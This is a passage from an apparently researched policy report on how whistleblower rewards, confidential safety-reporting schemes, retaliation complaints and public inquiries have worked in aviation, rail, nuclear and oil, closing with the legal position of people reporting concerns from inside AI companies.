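Rewards could lead people to make up allegations or, less seriously, to report whatever they have and leave the government to check it. Either behavior should reduce the share of reports that investigators confirm.

Dey and colleagues found that the government intervened in a larger percentage of lawsuits when the rewards were higher. Intervention doesn't prove that a claim is true, because the government may prefer cases with a lot of money at stake. But if the extra lawsuits had been mostly worthless, the percentage should have fallen.

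The procedure probably explains much of this result. A False Claims Act whistleblower needs detailed evidence and usually a lawyer, who often works for a share of the winnings and so has little reason to take a hopeless case. A telephone hotline that paid for tips would lack this filter, so the result might not apply to it.

Protection can also attract self-interested reports. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could report a doubtful violation and then claim that her dismissal was retaliation. The research on unemployment benefits is somewhat reassuring because regulators found more violations when complaints increased, but it can't show how many of the additional complaints were false.

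Even a truthful whistleblower may have a reason to delay reporting. If a hospital's fraud grows from $2 million to $6 million over a year, a clerk who waits that year to report it triples her reward. The law discourages waiting by paying only the first person to file, so she may lose the whole reward to a colleague. This deters her less if no one else knows about the fraud. The government can recover most of the money it loses during a year's delay in a fraud case, but when the problem is a reactor's safety, an accident might happen before anyone reports it.

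### What would a reward for reporting a danger be a share of?

Reward schemes suit fraud because a court can calculate how much money was lost. A worker who reports a danger in time prevents the loss, so there may be no money to give the worker a share of.

The simplest substitute is to pay whistleblowers a share of the fine. US vehicle safety law already does this, with rewards of 10% to 30% of the penalties when they exceed $1 million. But the size of the fine may have little to do with how serious the danger is. A quarter of a $15,000 fine is $3,750, and few people would risk a career for that. A danger that breaks no rule produces no fine at all, which is also a problem for proposals to reward people who report dangers at AI companies.

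A regulator could instead try to pay a share of the expected harm. Suppose a faulty valve could cause an accident costing $1 billion. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $100,000 and a 20% reward would be $20,000. If the chance were 1 in 100, the reward would be $2 million. The whistleblower and the company would therefore have reason to dispute the probability, and once somebody had replaced the valve, no later event could settle the dispute.

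A fixed payment for each category of danger would avoid that calculation. For example, the regulator might publish a payment of $500,000 for reporting a disabled emergency system, due once its inspectors confirmed the fault. Fixed payments would be crude, and they would give workers the most reason to look for faults that inspectors can easily confirm. An engineer could collect for reporting a pump that had missed its tests, but she might get nothing for a well-founded suspicion about a system that neither she nor the inspectors understood.

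## Reporting schemes, complaint statistics and staff surveys

Whistleblowers usually accuse somebody else, but many facts that could prevent an accident are about the reporter's own mistakes. A pilot who misreads a chart and notices in time may be the only person who knows that the chart is confusing, and she has little reason to tell a regulator that could suspend her licence. A confidential reporting scheme is meant to collect such facts by hiding the reporter's identity and limiting punishment. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports since 1976.

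### How the aviation scheme works

In October 1974 a United Airlines incident foreshadowed the crash of a TWA airliner that December, but United told only its own pilots. According to *CALLBACK*, the newsletter of the reporting scheme that NASA later ran, there was no system for sharing such details with other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. In April 1976 it brought in NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish pilots, to run a new system funded by the FAA. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's reason for using NASA, which was that the FAA's own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

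According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then sends the reporter back the strip of the form with their name and address on it, removes every other identifying detail and destroys the original. Analysts combine reports of the same event into one record. They choose which reports to study in detail, and those go into a public database.

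The returned strip is the reporter's proof that she filed. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude and the FAA learns of it from radar. The FAA may still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if

- she broke the rule by accident,
- the case involves no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unqualified or incompetent,
- the FAA has not found a violation against her in the previous five years, and
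- she can prove that she reported within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so it doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its own pilot. It also excludes accidents, so a pilot can't use a report to escape punishment after a crash.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It sends "alert bulletins" for urgent problems and "for your information" notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of both with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. By the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After a 2023 notice about Los Angeles airport, a representative promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway, so that nobody would mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA can't order such changes, and the alerts don't show how many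 of these hazards the airports would have found on their own.

### Why a count of reports can't measure danger

The number of reports made to NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme doesn't track how dangerous flying is. NASA received about 400 reports a month when the scheme began in 1976 and 8,841 a month in 2023. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a charter aviation safety foundation, gives a monthly average of about 11,000 for the first part of 2025. That is more than 25 times the 1976 figure, but flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that doesn't mean that each remaining flight was safer.

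The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose airline A has 100 incidents in a year and its pilots report 60% of them, while airline B has 300 and its pilots report 10%. Airline A will have 60 reports and airline B will have 30, even though airline B had three times as many incidents. A regulator who punished airline A for its 60 reports would soon receive fewer reports, without making anyone safer.

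Monthly reports to ACSF's reporting programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the January figure, and that training and compliance had since improved, but also that fewer people might be taking part. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

A few people can also distort the total number of tips. Two people sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) more than 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The SEC pays for useful tips, and it now bars people who repeatedly claim rewards for cases unconnected to their tips.

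The reports in the NASA database are better evidence about how things go wrong than about how often. If fifty pilots describe the same misleading chart, they have probably found a real problem, even if nobody can work out how many others misread it.

### Close calls on the railroads

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) covers the whole United States, so researchers can't compare American pilots who have it with similar American pilots who don't. Railroads allow a better comparison because the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) introduced its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) at a few sites at a time. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the first four sites, which were parts of Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak, for five years each.

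A worker who saw or caused a close call wrote to an outside body, which was NASA for part of the trial. That body removed the names and passed the report to a local team of workers, managers and an inspector from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). The team looked for causes and proposed fixes, which senior managers could accept or refuse. In return for the report, the railroad and the FRA agreed not to punish the worker for the events the scheme covered.

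Ranney and colleagues number the sites instead of naming them.

| Site | Change in derailments | Compared with | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (freight) | 41% fewer due to human error | Its own past; a similar area of the same railroad did not change | Left |
| 2 (passenger) | 30% fewer due to damaged switches | The years before the scheme and months when nobody reported a damaged switch | Stayed |
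| 3 (passenger) | 20% fewer in its yards (not significant) | Its own past | Stayed |
| 4 (freight) | 41% fewer due to human error (not significant) | Its own past; areas outside the scheme fell by 39% | Left |

Sites 1 and 4 both had a 41% fall, and without comparison areas both would have looked like successes. But at Site 4, human-error derailments fell almost as much where workers couldn't use the scheme. Site 4 had only two to four such derailments a year, so a modest benefit could also have gone undetected. The 20% fall at Site 3 is hard to interpret because there was no comparison area to show what would have happened without the scheme.

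The result at Site 2 has the clearest explanation. A train can damage a switch by running through it when it is set the wrong way. Crews used to try to repair the damage themselves so that managers wouldn't find out, but they sometimes did it badly, which could derail the next train. Under the scheme they could tell a manager without fear of punishment, and qualified staff repaired the switch at once. Site 2 also had unusually heavy snow during the trial, which can cause derailments, and Ranney and colleagues estimate that the drop would have been close to 50% with normal snowfall.

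Injuries at Site 2 were also 18% lower while its team was carrying out fixes aimed at reducing them. This result is weaker because team members helped choose which fixes counted. The other three sites showed no measurable change in injuries.

Disciplinary hearings fell by 39% at Site 3, saving an estimated $890,000 at $10,000 a hearing. Managers at Site 1 estimated a fall of about 90%. But a scheme that promises not to punish people will reduce hearings even if it makes nobody safer, so these falls are evidence of lower costs and less ill feeling, not of better safety.

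### Why the results differed

Workers at Site 4 filed more than three times as many reports per person as workers at any other site. Many reports lacked the detail the team needed to find a cause. Ranney and colleagues blame a breakdown of trust. Workers came to treat a report as a way to escape punishment, managers brought in a harsher disciplinary system, and one worker lost six months of work over an offence related to his report. The local union did not help carry out the fixes.

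At the other sites, a senior manager championed the scheme, workers helped make the changes, and both sides settled disputes in a way that kept people reporting. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on four sites. Causation could also run partly the other way, since people who see fewer derailments have more reason to cooperate and to praise the scheme in interviews. The FRA sponsored the evaluation, and one of its five authors worked there.

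The railroad at Site 1 left the scheme despite its 41% fall because it was not confident that NASA's national database would protect its identity and its workers'. Site 4 wanted to protect crew members only if the whole crew reported, but the national unions would not agree.

Later evaluations found similar problems. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, list thin reports, slow processing and the difficulty of hiding a reporter's identity at a small railroad. They classified about 44% of the railroads' fixes as administrative or organisational, 27% as "symbolic" and only 16% as engineering changes. A new sign may be the right fix for a confusing junction, but it works only if crews read it.

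All of the largest freight railroads committed in March 2023 to joining the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers one railroad's initial pilot, with train crews at three terminals. Workers there doubted that the scheme would protect them. The pilot was due to last 12 months, and the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. One terminal's team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it locally. Its members thought other terminals probably had the same problem, but they did not pass the fix on. The evaluation looked at how the pilot ran and did not measure accidents.

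### What happens to people who claim retaliation

Confidential reporting schemes aim to prevent employers from punishing workers who report problems. A worker who is punished anyway can complain to OSHA, which handles retaliation claims under more than 20 federal laws. She can't complain anonymously, because OSHA has to investigate her particular case. GAO counted the complaints that ended well for the worker.

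| Outcome | 2018 | 2023 | Total, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated | 44 | 23 | 203 |
| Settled through OSHA | 341 | 509 | 2,315 |
| Settled outside OSHA's process | 354 | 359 | 2,255 |
| All favourable outcomes | 739 | 891 | 4,773 |

OSHA upheld about 4% of the complaints in the table, and the rest were settled. The table leaves out complaints that OSHA dismissed or workers withdrew, so it does not give a success rate. Even a complete count of upheld complaints would be hard to interpret.

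Suppose that 100 workers complain and 30 of them suffered retaliation (the figures are invented). Employers settle 25 of the 30 genuine cases because they expect to lose, and 10 of the other 70 because a settlement is cheaper than a lawyer. OSHA upholds two of the five remaining genuine cases and dismisses all the other unsettled ones. It has upheld 2% of complaints, and 37% have ended in the worker's favour if settlements are included, but neither figure matches the 30% of workers who suffered retaliation.

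A low rate of upheld complaints could mean that most complainants are wrong about why they lost their jobs. It could equally mean that employers settle the strong cases, or that retaliation is hard to prove because the employer holds the records. Some victims of retaliation also lose because they file late or because no statute covers what they reported. The fall in upheld complaints from 44 to 23 also has several possible explanations, including the rise in settlements over the same years.

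Comparing outcomes under different laws could help show whether the difficulty of proof explains most of the losses. If it does, nuclear workers should win more often than workers under the Clean Air Act, who have more to prove. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups work in different industries and may have different kinds of disputes.

Delay also makes settlements harder to interpret. Under some of the laws, a worker must typically wait 180 or 210 days before taking an undecided case to federal court. A worker who has gone seven months without a salary may accept a poor offer, and GAO would still count the settlement as a favourable outcome.

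Confidentiality can hurt the person it is meant to protect. Workers who report tax fraud to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can bring retaliation claims to OSHA, but the law forbids the IRS from confirming to OSHA that they reported anything. The IRS has asked Congress to change this in every annual report since fiscal year 2021.

### Agreements that deter reports without being enforceable

A non-disclosure agreement can legitimately protect a trade secret. But if it forbids a worker to discuss "any company information" with anyone, she may think it also forbids her to talk to a regulator. Specialists interviewed by GAO said that courts probably won't enforce such a broad agreement against a whistleblower, but that it could still deter her because she may not know this.

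The insider's decision depends on what she believes about her legal risk. Suppose breaking the agreement would cost her $500,000 if the company won in court, and the company's real chance of winning is 2%. Her expected loss is $10,000. If she thinks the chance is 30%, she will act as though her expected loss were $150,000. A lawyer could correct her, but legal fees are another deterrent, according to two of the specialists.

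GAO has limited evidence that overly restrictive or unclear agreements discourage reports. It interviewed six organisations chosen for their experience, including groups that help whistleblowers, associations for fraud examiners and compliance staff, and an office of the House of Representatives. Most of them (at least four) said that such agreements could discourage reports. GAO did not survey workers or estimate how many reports went unmade. Campaigners Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) have since stated the point more firmly in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They write that GAO "found" that unenforceable NDAs have a chilling effect, and use this to argue for stronger protection at AI companies, where the best-known example of restrictive agreements is OpenAI's former exit agreements.

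The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more direct experience. Its officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate with investigations, or had withheld information, because of an NDA. Others talked to the FTC only after notifying the company under investigation, as their agreements required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. The FTC lost information or received it late in these cases, but the officials did not say how many there were.

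The FTC has published statements that agreements which impede its investigations are unenforceable, but this helps only workers who read the statements. OSHA refuses to approve a settlement that would stop a worker from talking to the government. The SEC goes furthest, because one of its rules prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a securities violation, including through an agreement. By November 2024 it had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reports, 11 of them in fiscal year 2024, and the largest penalty was $18 million.

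If staff stay quiet because they don't know the law, a short notice telling them that they may always talk to regulators should bring in more reports. It would do much less for workers who understand their rights but expect every other employer in their field to blacklist them, a fear one specialist raised with GAO. Researchers could distinguish these two causes of silence by sending the notice to randomly chosen offices first.

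### Asking staff whether they would speak up

Surveys can reach people who stay silent and so don't appear in complaint statistics. Ranney and colleagues surveyed workers at three of the railroad sites at the start, middle and end of the trial, and Site 3 ran its own survey. Workers' opinions of supervisors improved at every site. Workers at Sites 1 and 2 became more willing to use the reporting scheme, while those at Site 4 became less willing.

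At Site 4, workers also became more comfortable raising concerns with their supervisors, although the scheme had no detectable effect on derailments there. A better survey score is therefore weak evidence of fewer accidents. The improvement may still be worth having, since a worker who can talk to her supervisor may not need a formal scheme. Scores for relations between coworkers had little room to improve because they started very high.

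A staff survey's result can be far off if many people don't answer. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 300 of them answer a survey, and 80% of those, or 240 people, would report a serious hazard. The true figure for all staff is 24% if none of the other 700 would report one, and 94% if all of them would. The most frightened workers may be the least likely to answer, particularly when their employer runs the survey, so the true figure could easily be well below 80%.

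An open letter shows even less about how common a view is. Sayidali and colleagues describe one from June 2024, in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. The letter is good evidence that some insiders felt silenced, but because the signers were self-selected, it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed.

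Survey results also depend on whether the questions are about hypothetical or past behavior. People asked "Would you report a serious hazard?" may describe how they would like to act. Answers to "Did you see a hazard in the past year, and did you report it?" give a rough estimate of the share of known hazards that go unreported. Neither question can uncover hazards that nobody noticed, which have to be found by inspection.

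## Case histories of insiders, citizens' bodies and public inquiries

Surveys can estimate how many workers would report a hazard, but researchers need case histories to learn what happened after a particular warning. For each case, they also need to ask whether the problem would have come to light without the warning.

### Zimmer

Cincinnati Gas & Electric, the lead builder of the Zimmer nuclear plant in Moscow, Ohio, tried to save money by skimping on quality control, according to Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant*. Thomas Applegate, a private detective the utility had hired to investigate time-card cheating, alleged that construction was faulty. An NRC investigator, Gerald Phillip, looked into his allegations in 1980 and found far less than later inquiries did.

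Applegate then turned to the Government Accountability Project (GAP), a group that helps whistleblowers. GAP bypassed the regional office and, in its *Request for an Investigation Pursuant to 5 USC §1206(b)(7)*, asked the Special Counsel, a federal official who handles disclosures about government agencies, to make the NRC's chairman answer charges against Phillip. The NRC's internal auditors also criticised Phillip's work. He replied in *Comments on OIA Report on the Adequacy of IE Investigation* that they had misunderstood its purpose, saying that he had not set out to vindicate or discredit Applegate and that reporting back to the person who complained was a secondary aim. He had a point, because an investigator who checks only whether each allegation is literally true can miss a larger problem behind them, but his own inquiry had missed the larger problem at Zimmer.

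In early 1981 the NRC investigated again, this time using allegations from GAP and current and former workers. The NRC (1982) described a widespread breakdown in the utility's management of the project, with breaches of twelve of the NRC's eighteen quality assurance criteria. The utility paid a $200,000 penalty for failing to run an acceptable quality programme, keeping false records, and intimidating and harassing its quality inspectors. According to Time, the violations eventually numbered about 15,000. The NRC halted construction in November 1982, and by May 1984 the owners had abandoned Zimmer as a nuclear plant (NRC, 1984). They later converted it to burn coal.

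The warnings therefore prevented a hazard by helping to end a project with $1.6 billion at stake. Some of the trouble would probably have surfaced without Applegate. An NRC investigator later testified that in January 1981 he was already looking into four separate allegations from a former quality control inspector at Zimmer. But the first inquiry had found little, so without GAP's pressure the NRC might have taken much longer to learn the extent of the problem.

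### Millstone

Nuclear fuel gives off a lot of heat when it first leaves a reactor, and less as the days pass. At Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut, Northeast Utilities was moving fuel into the storage pool sooner than the plant's safety analysis assumed, and often moved the whole core at once. This shortened refuelling but put more heat into the pool, so operators would have less time to respond if the cooling failed.

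George Galatis, an engineer at the company, noticed the discrepancy in 1992 and spent more than two years raising it with his managers. In 1995 he and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC. According to the NRC (1996), they alleged that the company had knowingly broken its licence for about 20 years, and they asked the agency to refuse the company a licence amendment on refuelling practices. NRC staff held a public meeting near the plant that November.

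The NRC eventually cited the company for four violations. It found that the company had shown "careless disregard" for the rules by moving fuel early without the necessary analysis and by cooling the pool with arrangements that nobody had analysed or approved. The company had also twice given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information. The company had shut the reactor down on 4 November 1995, a few days before the public meeting, and never restarted it. According to the NRC's *Millstone*, the company certified the permanent closure in July 1998.

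The disclosure also affected other plants. When the NRC reviewed refuelling nationwide, it found that nine sites, with fifteen reactors, had to change either their practices or the licence documents that described them. But it judged the safety margins adequate, and changing a document to match what a plant already does may not make the plant safer. The case shows that Galatis was right about the rules, but it is weaker evidence that he prevented an accident.

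The violation would probably not have come out without Galatis, who had compared the practice of full-core offloads with the safety analysis. The NRC's inspector general found that agency staff had known about the offloads but had not recognised that they conflicted with the analysis.

### Boeing

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. In 2015, a Boeing engineer had emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. No one raised the concern outside the company in a way that led to action, and congressional investigators published the email only after the crashes.

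In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, gave a more forceful warning, urging the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Pierson later took his concerns to the chief executive, federal agencies and Congress. His warning, often described as a prediction of the crashes, was about production quality, whereas the flaw in MCAS was in its design. Ethiopian investigators did blame an electrical fault for the false sensor reading in the second crash, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

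John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina, complained among other things that the factory was losing track of defective parts. The FAA upheld part of his complaint in 2017, finding that Boeing could not account for at least 53 defective parts. His retaliation claim was still unresolved when he died in 2024.

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The existing aviation whistleblower law covered airlines and their contractors, but it was unclear whether it protected manufacturers' own staff. The new act expressly covered manufacturers and their suppliers, and required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS so that the regulator would depend less on someone volunteering the information.

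An expert panel that Congress ordered in the act reported in 2024 that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against the employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, for instance through their pay. The correction to MCAS came from the accident investigations, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors only after regulators had grounded the fleet.

### Diablo Canyon: hearings and a drawing

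Outsiders and an insider both dealt with the question of whether the Diablo Canyon plant in California could survive an earthquake. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) received construction permits for its two reactors in 1968 and 1970, on the assumption that the nearest significant fault was a safe distance away. According to *Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant*, an account by the campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap, local intervenors had asked the licensing board to hear an afternoon of testimony from a geologist about a possible closer fault, and the board refused. In the early 1970s, companies exploring for oil found the Hosgri Fault within three miles of the site.

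When intervenors asked the Atomic Energy Commission to stop construction, it let the work continue but ordered an extensive re-examination of the earthquake design (*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, D.C. Circuit, 1984). An NRC appeal board approved the design on 16 June 1981. A month later, a licensing board approved PG&E's quality assurance programme, according to the Joint Intervenors (1983), the groups opposing the licence. On 21 September the commissioners authorised a licence to load fuel and run low-power tests.

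That same day, an engineer in the PG&E group that designed pipe hangers became suspicious of a drawing. The NRC had told nuclear plants to compare their piping as built with the piping in their earthquake calculations. When the engineer did this for Unit 2, the diagrams labelled "Unit 2" did not seem to match the building. *Abnormal Occurrence Recommendation*, a memo from Dircks, the NRC's executive director, to the commissioners, explains what had happened.

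The two reactor buildings are mirror images. In March 1977 PG&E gave its earthquake consultant diagrams of Unit 2. The consultant did not know about the mirroring and assumed that both buildings had the same layout. PG&E then took the consultant's results to be for Unit 1. The calculations therefore put heavy cooling fans in the wrong places, so some pipe supports were too weak for the vertical shaking they might face and others were stronger than necessary. PG&E had to modify 31 supports in Unit 1.

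The engineer told a supervisor within a day. A senior engineer knew by 24 September, and managers called the consultant on the 25th. On the 27th the plant superintendent told the NRC's resident inspector. Further checks found more errors. For example, the earthquake analysis required two pipe shock absorbers that nobody had designed or installed. The NRC suspended the licence on 19 November. It told Congressman Leon Panetta that if it had known about the errors, it would not have issued the licence until they were resolved. Checking and modifying the design took more than two million hours of professional work, roughly a year's work for a thousand people.

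The hearings did not find the error. The intervenors' experts had argued about how hard the ground might shake, whereas the engineer found the error by comparing a drawing with a building. The transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Diablo Canyon* (1981) shows that the figure with the wrong layout came from the report on the Hosgri re-examination, the subject of the hearings. An outsider could have read that report for years without learning that the two units were swapped in the figure.

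The engineer wasn't a whistleblower in the usual sense either, because the managers listened and the company reported the problem itself. Much of the credit belongs to the NRC, which had ordered all plants to compare their piping with the calculations. Because of that order, somebody at PG&E would probably have found the mistake eventually, but perhaps not before Unit 1 was running. Protesters had just ended a two-week demonstration at the site, with 1,901 arrests, according to The Press' *More flaws in new N-plant* (1981), but nothing suggests that the protest prompted the check.

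Once the error was public, intervenors could cite it in asking the appeal board to reopen the question of quality assurance, and the board agreed to do so for the plant's design. In fifteen days of hearings, they questioned the engineers who had checked PG&E's work. According to the Joint Intervenors, a PG&E witness gave figures ranging from 50% to 80% for the share of the design unrelated to earthquakes that the reviewers had covered, and conceded that the highest was "soft". The board still found that the checks gave adequate confidence in Unit 1. The D.C. Circuit upheld the licences in 1984. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which ended a dozen years of opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Let Calif. A-Plant License Stand*.

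### Allegations that did not hold up

Insiders at Diablo Canyon also made many allegations that the appeal board rejected. Virgil Tennyson, a former quality assurance manager at one of the plant's contractors, gave a sworn statement to lawyers for California's governor. He said he had been under constant pressure to cut corners, and that a project manager had ordered staff to remove the red tags that marked faulty work. If this was true, unsafe work could have gone uncorrected.

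The appeal board let the parties cross-examine Tennyson in July 1983. According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1983), he was right that staff had removed tags too early, in breach of the contractor's procedures, but he did not know that workers had apparently already fixed the faults underneath. The incident also seemed to be isolated. Tennyson had also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had done anything about an ironworker who harassed an inspector. He did not know that the ironworker had been dismissed immediately.

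The next year, the intervenors submitted about 200 charges with affidavits from current and former workers. The board found that none raised a significant safety issue, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1984), but some of the charges did point to real errors. NRC staff had also found more mistakes than they expected in computer calculations for small pipe supports, and made PG&E redo all the calculations. Of the 357 supports, the 342 rechecked so far all met the design criteria, and none needed modification.

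The board left one charge open. PG&E had said that bolts with their heads cut off were acceptable as studs in the reactor's containment, but the intervenors had obtained a contractor's memo to the contrary. The board ordered PG&E to explain, so this one internal document helped the intervenors more than hundreds of pages of affidavits had.

The board would not accept anonymous affidavits, because it could not judge whether an unidentified witness was competent, or even existed. Workers therefore had to give the board their names to support an intervenor's case. NRC staff could still investigate anonymous charges, and had looked into a great many at Diablo Canyon.

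A regulator's own employees can also raise doubts that their agency rejects. Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, filed a formal dissent called a *Differing Professional Opinion*. He pointed out that a 2011 PG&E report had found three local faults capable of shaking the ground much harder than the plant's design basis assumed, and argued that the NRC had not enforced the plant's licence. According to the Santa Barbara Independent, the agency concluded that the plant could withstand shaking from the fault at the centre of the dispute. The NRC was judging a complaint about its own conduct, so its conclusion carries less weight than an independent body's would.

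### A citizens' council with a guaranteed budget

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress identified complacency in the industry and among regulators as a root cause, and as a remedy it required a citizens' council for the sound in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, according to the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council's *About the Council*.

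By then local people had already negotiated a contract with Alyeska, the company that runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez. The contract guarantees the council annual funding and independence from Alyeska for as long as oil flows through the pipeline, and gives it access to Alyeska's facilities. This makes the council harder to abolish than Wisconsin's Public Intervenor was. The council can't veto anything, but its founders wanted Alyeska to follow a formal, verifiable process for seriously considering its advice, according to a report they sent to the state legislature as the RCAC.

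The council's influence on tanker escorts is well documented. The 1990 act required two escort vessels only for single-hulled tankers, so the rule would have lapsed as companies replaced them with double-hulled ships. The council campaigned to keep two escorts for every laden tanker, and Congress wrote that into law in 2010. The council also helped pay for studies in the 1990s of how to stop a disabled tanker from drifting aground. More powerful tugs arrived after these studies. According to a presentation by Alyeska (2023), one escort is tied to the tanker's stern for the first part of the voyage, and tankers slow to 6 knots in the Valdez Narrows.

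Some of this would have happened without the council, since the spill had made escorts politically hard to oppose. The council probably mattered more in later years, when public attention had faded and a rule was about to expire. Nobody can measure its effect on spills, because large spills are too rare.

In 2016 Alyeska rejected a bid from Crowley, which had helped to escort tankers for more than 25 years. The council's leader, Donna Schantz, said the decision surprised her and many others in Valdez (Alaska Public Media, *Plan to replace tanker escort in Prince William Sound raises concerns*, 2016). The council had a permanent budget and a legal mandate, but it did not know in advance about one of the most important safety decisions at the port.

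Insiders can also use the council. After current and former Alyeska workers brought it their concerns, it commissioned Billie Pirner Garde, a lawyer who had represented nuclear whistleblowers, to review risks and safety culture at the terminal. As an outside body with money and technical staff, the council could pursue the workers' concerns, and it learned facts that it could not have observed itself.

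### Questions before approval and after an accident

Britain held one of the longest public inquiries in its history before it approved the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The Central Electricity Generating Board, a state-owned company, wanted to build the country's first pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, heard about 16 million words of evidence over 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985. The inquiry cost millions of pounds, and the generating board could charge its share to electricity customers, but the government refused to fund the objectors.

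The objectors could cross-examine the board's witnesses on almost anything, from the strength of the reactor vessel to the price of coal. Layfield recommended approval in his January 1987 report, provided the nuclear inspectorate was satisfied with the safety case. The government consented that March, six years after the application. The planning conditions dealt mainly with local matters such as construction traffic, and the inspectorate still decided on the reactor's safety through licensing.

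Few, if any, of the reactor's safety features seem to have come from the inquiry. The board had added safety systems to the original American design before the hearings opened, partly to satisfy the inspectorate and perhaps also to have a design that would survive cross-examination. Like the American intervenors' objections to emergency cooling, the inquiry did more for general policy than for the plant itself. Its clearest effect came from Layfield's recommendation that the safety regulator publish its views on how much risk people should have to tolerate. The regulator did so in 1988, in guidance that regulators then applied well beyond nuclear power.

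The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates after an accident has happened. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the plug at the factory to allow a repair, and somebody had put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the plug.

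The NTSB held a two-day public hearing that August. Staff experts question sworn witnesses first at these hearings, followed by the "parties" (companies, unions and agencies with technical knowledge of the accident) and the board's members. The NTSB does not let lawyers for victims or insurers act for a party, and it does not decide who is liable. These rules make the hearing less adversarial than a licensing case, but they also leave passengers and campaign groups able only to watch. A Boeing executive said at the hearing that the company was redesigning the plug so that workers could not close it unless it was secure. The NTSB could not have ordered that change, because it can only make recommendations.

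The NTSB needed two days of hearings where Layfield needed 340, mainly because investigators already knew from the accident which parts of the aircraft to ask about. Layfield had to consider every way an unbuilt reactor might fail, and neither he nor the objectors could have known to ask about a defect as specific as four missing bolts. An inquiry before approval is better suited to large choices that are very expensive to reverse, such as whether to build a plant near a fault. Questioning after an accident is cheaper and more precise, but it requires an accident that people survive. If a hazard's first accident could be catastrophic, investigators would have to hold such hearings on near misses, which somebody would first have to report.

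### Which warnings become famous

Applegate, Galatis and Pierson are well known because events seemed to prove them right, while few people remember Tennyson. Famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often warnings are correct.

In the earlier invented example, a regulator received 61 reports, of which 12 were right. If journalists wrote about half of the correct reports and one of the 49 false alarms, a reader would know of seven whistleblowers, six of whom had been right. The reader might conclude that about 86% of warnings are correct, when the true figure is about 20%.

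Most people who complain never become publicly known. Between 2010 and 2016, workers at American nuclear plants filed 687 complaints alleging retaliation for raising safety concerns, according to the Better Government Association's *'Nobody Really Cares'*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission investigated about a third of them and upheld none, though it was ruling on the retaliation claims rather than the safety concerns. A collection of famous cases would include hardly any of these people, so it would make reporting look far more effective than it was for them.

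Warnings that cause no trouble also don't become famous. The engineer who questioned the drawing at Diablo Canyon set off one of the largest design reviews in the history of nuclear power, but Dircks's memo to the commissioners does not name the engineer.

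## What the law gives people who report from inside AI companies

At Millstone, George Galatis compared what the plant did with what its safety analysis allowed, and the difference was a violation. A researcher at a frontier developer often has no comparable standard to check her employer against. No American law requires a licence to train an AI model, and few rules specify how securely a company must test one. A researcher may therefore believe her employer is endangering the public even though it complies with every law.

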